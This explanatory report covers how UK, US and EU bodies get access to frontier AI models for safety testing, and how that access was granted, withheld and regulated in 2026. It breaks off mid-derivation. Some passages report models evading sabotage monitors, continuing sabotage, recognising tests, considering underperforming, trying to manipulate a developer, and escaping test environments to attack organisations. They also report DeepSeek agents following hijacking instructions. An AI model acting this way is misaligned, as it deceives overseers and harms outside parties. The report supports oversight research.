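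Observers have a better chance of catching a model that evades monitoring if they see more than its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor designed for that test, with access to the model's reasoning, actions and outputs, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI also stressed that most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to hide. It still concluded that developers need ways of checking a model that do not depend on its written reasoning. Access to reasoning will also be less useful to outside testers if models become better at controlling what they write.

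### Checkpoints

Anthropic gave AISI early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for cyber tests and a pre-release checkpoint for sabotage tests. AISI used cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of linked steps. Mythos 5 completed one range, a company network called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

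AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether the newer model was worse at attacking industrial systems. The history of Mythos Preview is a good reason for caution, because two checkpoints with that public name produced different results. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* already described a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A month after the model's announcement, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

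A change of method can have a similar effect. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 2% in the later one. For the later report, AISI reran its tests on the older models' release checkpoints and made its scenarios more realistic. Either change could explain the difference. To compare results over time, readers need to know which checkpoint and which test the testers used.

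Access to early checkpoints lets testers report before a release, but the developer decides each time whether to grant it. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on September 1, 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Token probabilities

AISI had one form of grey-box access when it tested Mythos 5. Through an interface that Anthropic does not offer to the public, AISI could see the probabilities the model assigned to certain tokens in its output. It used these probabilities in new methods, developed with Anthropic and others, for making test scenarios more realistic.

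Tests need to be realistic because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mythos 5's output never mentioned that it might be in a test when AISI let it work normally, and did so 1.3% of the time when it had to continue the sabotage. AISI attributed these low rates mainly to the new methods.

The results were less reassuring when AISI asked the models directly to tell real data from synthetic copies. Shown one of each, Mythos 5 picked out the real data 84% of the time, against 72% for Mythos Preview. The new methods barely helped here. AISI could not rule out that a model could recognise a test and act on that knowledge without writing anything about it. Token probabilities reveal more than a finished answer, but they still measure what the model might write next.

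### The American agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. The new agreements provide for joint research and for testing models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

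CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also includes tests after release, so the number of pre-release tests is unknown. CAISI did not say which developers had supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, or what those developers had removed. A model with its classifiers turned off and a helpful-only version would both fit that description. Specialists from other parts of government may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

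The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials could ask questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations. They could hardly send such questions to an ordinary commercial service. The developer could run the model on its own secure servers or install a copy on a government network. In the second case, the weights would be on a government computer, even if officials could only send queries. CAISI did not say in its announcement where the model would run, or whether any classified test had taken place.

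### Fine-tuning, activations and weights

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned fine-tuning in its September 2025 account, although AISI has said that evaluators need it. Fine-tuning is also absent from CAISI's announcement and from AISI's summaries of its tests on Mythos 5. Institutes may have fine-tuned models without publishing the work.

A helpful-only version can replace fine-tuning for some purposes, because the developer has already trained away most of the refusals. But the developer chooses how to do that training and when to stop. Testers who could fine-tune a model themselves could train it on examples of a dangerous task and see whether its performance rose sharply. That would be a useful check on a helpful-only version such as Mythos 5's, which sometimes considered underperforming.

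The same accounts contain no case of an institute reading or changing a closed model's activations, computing its gradients, or holding a copy of its weights. Charnock and colleagues also observed in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Access to token probabilities for Mythos 5 is the nearest documented case, but it does not let the tester inspect or change the model's internals.

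Developers use activations in their own work. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, which AISI could not rule out. It also suppressed some of those signals to see how the model's behaviour changed. The probe that protects Fable 5 also reads activations in every conversation. Anthropic therefore has working tools for this kind of analysis, and could in principle let testers send requests to them without handing over the weights.

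The table lists the documented cases for closed models. Dates refer to the testing where the source gives them, and otherwise to publication.

| Type of access | Documented cases | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only versions | US AISI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for grading (2024). CAISI and AISI: Anthropic models (by September 2025). AISI: OpenAI models (from May 2025) | US AISI and UK AISI; Anthropic; OpenAI |
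| Reduced or removed safeguards, type not specified | CAISI: unnamed developers, "frequently" (by May 2026) | CAISI |
| Classifiers or other protections switched off | CAISI and AISI: unprotected Anthropic models (by September 2025). AISI: selected OpenAI protections and account bans (2025), Mythos 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic; OpenAI; iTnews |
| Safeguard prototypes | CAISI and AISI: Anthropic's classifiers (by September 2025). AISI: OpenAI's biological safeguards (from May 2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI |
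| Live classifier scores | CAISI and AISI: Anthropic (by September 2025) | Anthropic |
| Written reasoning of a safety monitor | AISI: OpenAI (from May 2025) | OpenAI |
| Written reasoning of the tested model | AISI: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (by June 2026) | AISI, in Anthropic's system card |
| Early or pre-release checkpoints | AISI: Mythos 5 (by June 2026) | AISI, in Anthropic's system card |
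| Safeguard documents | CAISI and AISI: Anthropic (by September 2025). AISI: OpenAI (from May 2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Token probabilities | AISI: Mythos 5 (by June 2026) | AISI, in Anthropic's system card |
| Fine-tuning | None in these accounts | – |
| Activations or gradients | None in these accounts | – |
| Copy of the weights | None in these accounts | – |

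## What can governments learn when they hold the weights?

Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Testers can then run a model on their own computers for as long as they like, keep their test questions secret, and retest exactly the same version later. They can also fine-tune it or read its activations. They do not need the developer's permission, but they get only what the developer chose to publish.

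### The network's joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used public question sets on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability. They knew some of these were probably too easy, but they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

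All three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics questions, but its scores differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in their limits on answer length and in how they extracted the final answers. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. In reading comprehension, the American institute got 82.7%, Singapore 77.5% and Britain 73.3%. The American staff had spent longer on their prompts and asked the model to reason step by step. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba.

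The institutes did not say whether they ran the weights themselves or used a hosted copy. They warned that results could change with the choice of host or with quantization, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory. Institutes that hold the same weights can track down such differences by agreeing on every setting. With a hosted model, they have to trust that the host has not changed anything between tests.

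Britain, Singapore and Japan led two more exercises in 2025, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States is not on the published lists of participants. The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July the participants tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network's stated aim throughout was to improve testing methods.

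### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has used open weights to test Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow hijacking instructions.

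CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using the developer's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The DeepSeek models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than the American models did, and this tendency must come from the weights because DeepSeek could not have added a filter on CAISI's machines. But running the weights locally also makes the jailbreak results harder to compare. Bare weights lack the safeguard classifiers that a developer can put around a hosted model, which may explain some of the gap between 94% and 8%.

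Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates". Readers who suspect a political motive can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, which they cannot do when an institute tests an unreleased model.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, but both scored 40% on another. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. CAISI did not say how it had run the model.

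Open weights also let an institute check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud chips and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark to check that a fault in its own set-up had not lowered the model's scores. UK AISI found a smaller gap on cyber skills alone. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them.

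CAISI described its set-up most fully when it tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit.

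Although CAISI had the weights, it ran only black-box tests, which it could also have run through an API. It did not test a version of the model with the trained refusals removed, although it noted that anyone with the weights can remove them. It therefore described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Testing a model before its weights are public can limit what institutes learn, as in the joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the model's "hosting setup", but does not explain the difficulty. They had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company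 network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the network in one of ten attempts. AISI planned fuller tests once the weights were out, and Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A model's score can vary between tests even when its weights stay the same. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the exploit benchmark, and about two weeks later the two institutes scored it at 24%. They did not explain the difference, but a change in the test set-up or chance could account for it.

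### A question for fine-tuning

A study from October 2026 shows what testers can learn when they can change a model's weights as well as run the model. It looks at protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Researchers use these models to estimate the effects of mutations, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Some developers therefore remove data on viruses before training, but they usually publish the weights, so anyone can try to put the missing knowledge back.

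Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, measured how hard it is to restore what filtering removes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing proteins and recorded when each caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size.

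The filtering worked at first. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's correlation for viral proteins by an average of 0.124 and hardly changed its results for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses.

Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even in the most expensive case, it took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. A rule of thumb helps put this in proportion. If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training, the number of calculations is roughly

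C ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest model had 3 billion weights and was trained on about 315 billion tokens, which works out to about 5.7 × 10²¹ calculations for training. Restoring its performance took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, about 0.4% of that number.

The price does not include finding the missing data, though most of it is public. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Larger models cost more to restore, so filtering might be a better obstacle in much larger ones.

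Filtering training data has held up better in language models than other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights. The AI Security Institute, which took part, said filtering could resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could still undo it for less than $100.

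Maiwald and colleagues could measure exactly what filtering had removed because they had also trained unfiltered versions of the same models. An inspector with a published model usually has no unfiltered version to compare it with. For example, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but they could not tell how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

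### What the weights leave out

Models with different training histories can behave almost identically. Maiwald and colleagues gave the restored 3-billion-weight model and its unfiltered twin the same further training on mutation data. On viral proteins left out of that further training, the two models' correlations differed by less than 0.001. An inspector who ran only this test could not have told which model was originally trained without viral data. Other tests might reveal a difference, but the inspector would need to know what to look for.

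The amount of computing power used in training is similarly hard to recover from the weights. An inspector can count the weights, but the files don't record how much text the model was trained on. If a developer trains the same design on ten times as much text, it uses ten times the computing power but gets files of the same size. The inspector could guess the computing power from the model's performance, but better data or methods also improve performance. Failed runs and discarded experiments do not show up in the final weights.

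Weights also give little evidence about where the training data came from. A model may reproduce a passage that it saw in training, but its weights do not include a list of sources. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that DeepSeek had very likely copied leading American models through unlawful distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Similarities between DeepSeek's answers and those of American models would be weak evidence of this, because American models' outputs are also widespread on the public internet and could have entered the training data that way. Nor could an inspector use the weights to check the committee's claims about DeepSeek's advanced chips, because different chips can carry out the same training.

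GLM-5.2 is a useful example because CAISI had its weights and described how it ran them.

| Question about GLM-5.2 | What an inspector could learn from the weights |
|---|---|
| How large is it, and how is it built? | The number of weights, their format and the arrangement of layers |
| What can it do? | A great deal, through repeated tests and fine-tuning, though a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent |
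| How well does it resist misuse? | How often it refuses, and how easily someone could remove the refusals |
| Is another file an exact copy? | Yes or no, by comparing the two files |
| How much computing power did Z.ai use? | A rough guess at best |
| What data did Z.ai use? | Fragments and hints, but no full list |
| Which chips did Z.ai use, and where? | Nothing reliable |
| Does Z.ai have earlier or stronger models that it has not published? | Nothing reliable |
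| Which version do Z.ai's customers use? | Nothing certain |
| Where are copies running? | Nothing |

CAISI had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to test, because Z.ai had released both a full-precision version and a smaller, quantized one. It tested the smaller version because it "seems to be" the one that Z.ai runs for its users, and cited a listing on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. CAISI could check its own copy thoroughly, but not the one on Z.ai's servers.

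Governments have to rely on other companies' records to find out how widely people use a model. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But a single download can supply thousands of machines, and some people never run what they download. OpenRouter counted 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in its first four weeks, according to Ticong, but that figure leaves out everyone who ran the model privately.

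## Who can grant, refuse or withdraw access?

A government needs no permission to test an open-weight model it has downloaded. Testing a closed model requires the developer's consent or a legal right. Britain and the United States rely on consent. The European Union has had enforceable powers to demand access since August 2026, but by early December it had publicly done no more than send companies questions. The developer's own government can also intervene. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

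### What consent leaves to the developer

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Neither the developers nor the institutes have published the full agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they guarantee any minimum access. In practice, developers have decided which model and version to provide, and when, as the untested release of Claude 3 and the faulty early version of o1 showed.

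Developers also have some influence over what the public learns. In 2025 the institutes left Anthropic and OpenAI to describe most of the access the companies had given. There is no public evidence that a developer has blocked a finding, and AISI has published embarrassing ones, including that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. But an institute that depends on developers to give it access again has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

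On July 8, 2026, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI already received recent "core" models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not received.

### The withheld models of 2026

In June of that year, the American government had already placed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, according to ITPro. Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the government wider early access. American officials thus used their power over exports to gain access without any law on testing. A company can enter a formally voluntary agreement partly because of this kind of pressure.

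Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing, and statements on the record support this. Anthropic described the model in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

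Anthropic's reason is less clear. The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, but that does not fit Politico's account of Claude 3.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems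 before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

The official may have been describing a recent policy, because in 2024 the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together before release. They could not have done so if Britain had had to wait for the Americans to finish. Under such a policy, AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra if American officials had finished first. Nobody has confirmed on the record whether AISI missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before their release.

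The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its decision (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

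Narayan said the same month that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. This does not establish whether AISI was testing the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that the reported White House request concerned, because the only model he named is Google's. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

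Better evidence came in December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra without their usual safeguards. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI therefore has access to at least one recent OpenAI model with reduced protections. It plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

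| Claim | Confirmed on the record | Resting on unnamed sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch | Yes, by Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter | Why Anthropic withheld it |
| The White House asked for American testing first | No | Politico's sources and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| The White House reversed the request | No | The Telegraph's report |
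| AISI was testing new models in October | Yes, by Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon | Which OpenAI and Anthropic models it had |
| AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards | Yes, by AISI in December | – |

### The unpublished American framework

A written American policy might settle whether Britain has to wait its turn, but the document most likely to contain one is not public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models by its deadline of August 1. The tests concern the models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework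 was final, but did not release it or say how testers would measure the models or when the framework would take effect. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework. CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is the same office that reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models.

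There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and details of hacking tests might help attackers. Those reasons hardly apply to the basic terms, such as who tests first, for how long, and what a company may refuse.

CAISI, renamed CAISSI that autumn, has also become less open. It published assessments of two Chinese models in July 2026, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the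 industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. If CAISSI tests a closed model and publishes nothing, outsiders don't learn the result or what access the developer gave.

The administration also wants companies to arrange their own checks. Developers that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. A company that hires its own auditor keeps much of the control over access.

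### The European right to demand access

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of tasks. The Commission's AI Office would carry out the evaluation. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation on two grounds. The AI Office may check whether a provider (the company responsible for the model) is meeting its obligations, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models could pose, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

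Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. After that, the Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines for refusing. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

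More detailed rules followed in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- queries through an API, or access from inside the company
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running
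- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. It can require the provider to turn off logging that would track the Commission's tests. A developer that can read a tester's questions might train its next model on them.

On paper, this goes much further than anything AISI or CAISI is known to have received for a closed model. But "access to model weights" could mean a copy on the Commission's computers or supervised work on the developer's servers, and each decision would have to specify which. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not simply demand everything on the list.

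The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts. It has to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object. These rules guard against conflicts of interest, but some of the most experienced testers work with the developers whose models the Commission would want to evaluate.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before a full investigation if it has initial evidence of a breach. These can include keeping a model off the European market. AISI has no such power, and can only give its findings to the developer, the government or the public.

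### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Under the European Code of Practice, by contrast, developers find their own outside evaluators. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can comply in another way. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless they have already shown that the model is about as safe as a comparable one or cannot find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. A developer that offers unattractive terms might find no evaluator, and regulators would then have to judge whether its efforts had been reasonable.

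The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives examples of adequate access, including activations, gradients, written reasoning, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but does not specify when each is necessary. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues interpret state-of-the-art access as their middle level, AL2, which combines grey-box access, such as log-probabilities, with substantial information about the model. If they are right, many of the documented government tests would fall short, because the public accounts describe only black-box access. AISI's access to Mythos 5's token probabilities is an exception.

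A regulator can easily check whether the Code's minimum of 20 business days was met, but would need technical expertise to judge whether the access was deep enough, for example whether an evaluator should have had gradients as well as log-probabilities.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

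These requests rest on a separate power. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and for other information it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The provider answers questions but does not have to hand over a model. The Commission must request information this way before it can demand access on the first ground in Article 92, which is checking compliance.

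The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's security incidents, in which their models had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. It sent the first requests in October and further questions on November 6. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

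According to Newsit, unnamed sources told Bloomberg in December that they expected formal investigations of both companies to open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. There is no public sign that the Commission has demanded access to a model under Article 92 or used its new powers to evaluate one.

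When the Commission demands a model, the developer may dispute whether the Act applies yet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Some legal experts conclude that the Act did not apply to the models in the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, but that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself.

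AISI usually tests models before release, when its findings can still change a developer's plans. If the Commission has to wait until a model is on the European market, its deeper access will come later than AISI's. The Commission might have had no right at all to demand access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered the model only to American organisations.

### The case for consent

Testing can move quickly when the company consents to it. AISI broke part of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours, and OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaw CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. By comparison, the Commission was still assessing answers to its questions four months after its powers took effect. Before it can fine a company, it must also allow at least 21 days for a response to its preliminary findings. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 21 days apart, so a regulator could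 still be waiting for an answer about one model when the company releases the next.

Supporters of consent can also argue that developers' staff speak more freely to a partner than to a regulator. In weekly meetings in 2025, OpenAI's staff discussed weaknesses in unfinished safeguards with AISI. If AISI had been able to fine OpenAI for those weaknesses, lawyers might have wanted to check every answer first. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee complete information. The Commission learned of some of the incidents from the news, and Virkkunen said that companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

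Developers can also choose to share more than a cautious regulator would demand. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will examine models while OpenAI is training them. Government institutes have not reported having this kind of access to closed models.

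However, OpenAI made this offer under considerable pressure. Its agents had breached Hugging Face in July, and it linked the assessments to its promises under the White House accord. OpenAI also chose the four evaluators and the questions they will study. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit such evaluators' access or stop working with them.

Deeper access also creates risks and extra work for the developer, which may be one reason to let it set the terms. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar precautions used in other industries could probably manage these problems. Such precautions would work equally well under a legal right to access.

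### The case for a legal right

Voluntary access works best with developers who already want outside testing. A company with something to hide can refuse, or offer a model version and testing period that make discovery unlikely. AISI's good relations with OpenAI did not help it get access to Mythos 5.1. With a legal right to access, an institute could demand the model that worries it most, choose its own experts and publish unwelcome results without risking future access.

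It could also plan further ahead. AISI spent five months preparing a single cyber test, and that much work is hard to justify if a developer or a foreign government can withdraw the models at short notice. The interruption in September supports this argument better than it supports the claim that developers cannot be trusted, because the White House seems to have caused at least part of it.

A British law would not fully solve that problem. Britain has no major AI developer, so Parliament's main leverage would be to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer could respond by keeping the model out of the country, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1 for other reasons. If the American government forbade the export of a model while British or European law required access to it, the company would have to break one government's rules or give up a market. Trump has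 already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

A legal right to access can coexist with voluntary access. Under the AI Act, a developer can volunteer more than the Commission demands, and the structured dialogue gives it a chance to do so before a formal request. The law can set a minimum, while voluntary cooperation provides the early model versions, weekly meetings and quick fixes that are harder to write into a regulation. It is unknown whether developers would keep cooperating after the first large fine. Voluntary agreements have so far produced far more testing than the European powers, but those powers are too new for this to be strong evidence against them.

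Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. eWEEK points out that Parliament would have to decide whether a testing requirement covered only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and access to the internet. A law that covered only the base model would leave out the conditions in which Mythos 5 tried to manipulate the software developer.

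## What do testers miss when access is limited?

Testers can miss an ability that a model has, whether they get access by consent or by law. Evaluators call this a false negative. It can happen because testers ask too few questions, prompt the model badly or mistake a refusal for inability, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. False negatives are serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer who trusts the result may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

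### What clean answers can rule out

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends it n requests chosen independently. The chance that every answer is harmless is

(1 − p)^n

The tester wants the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

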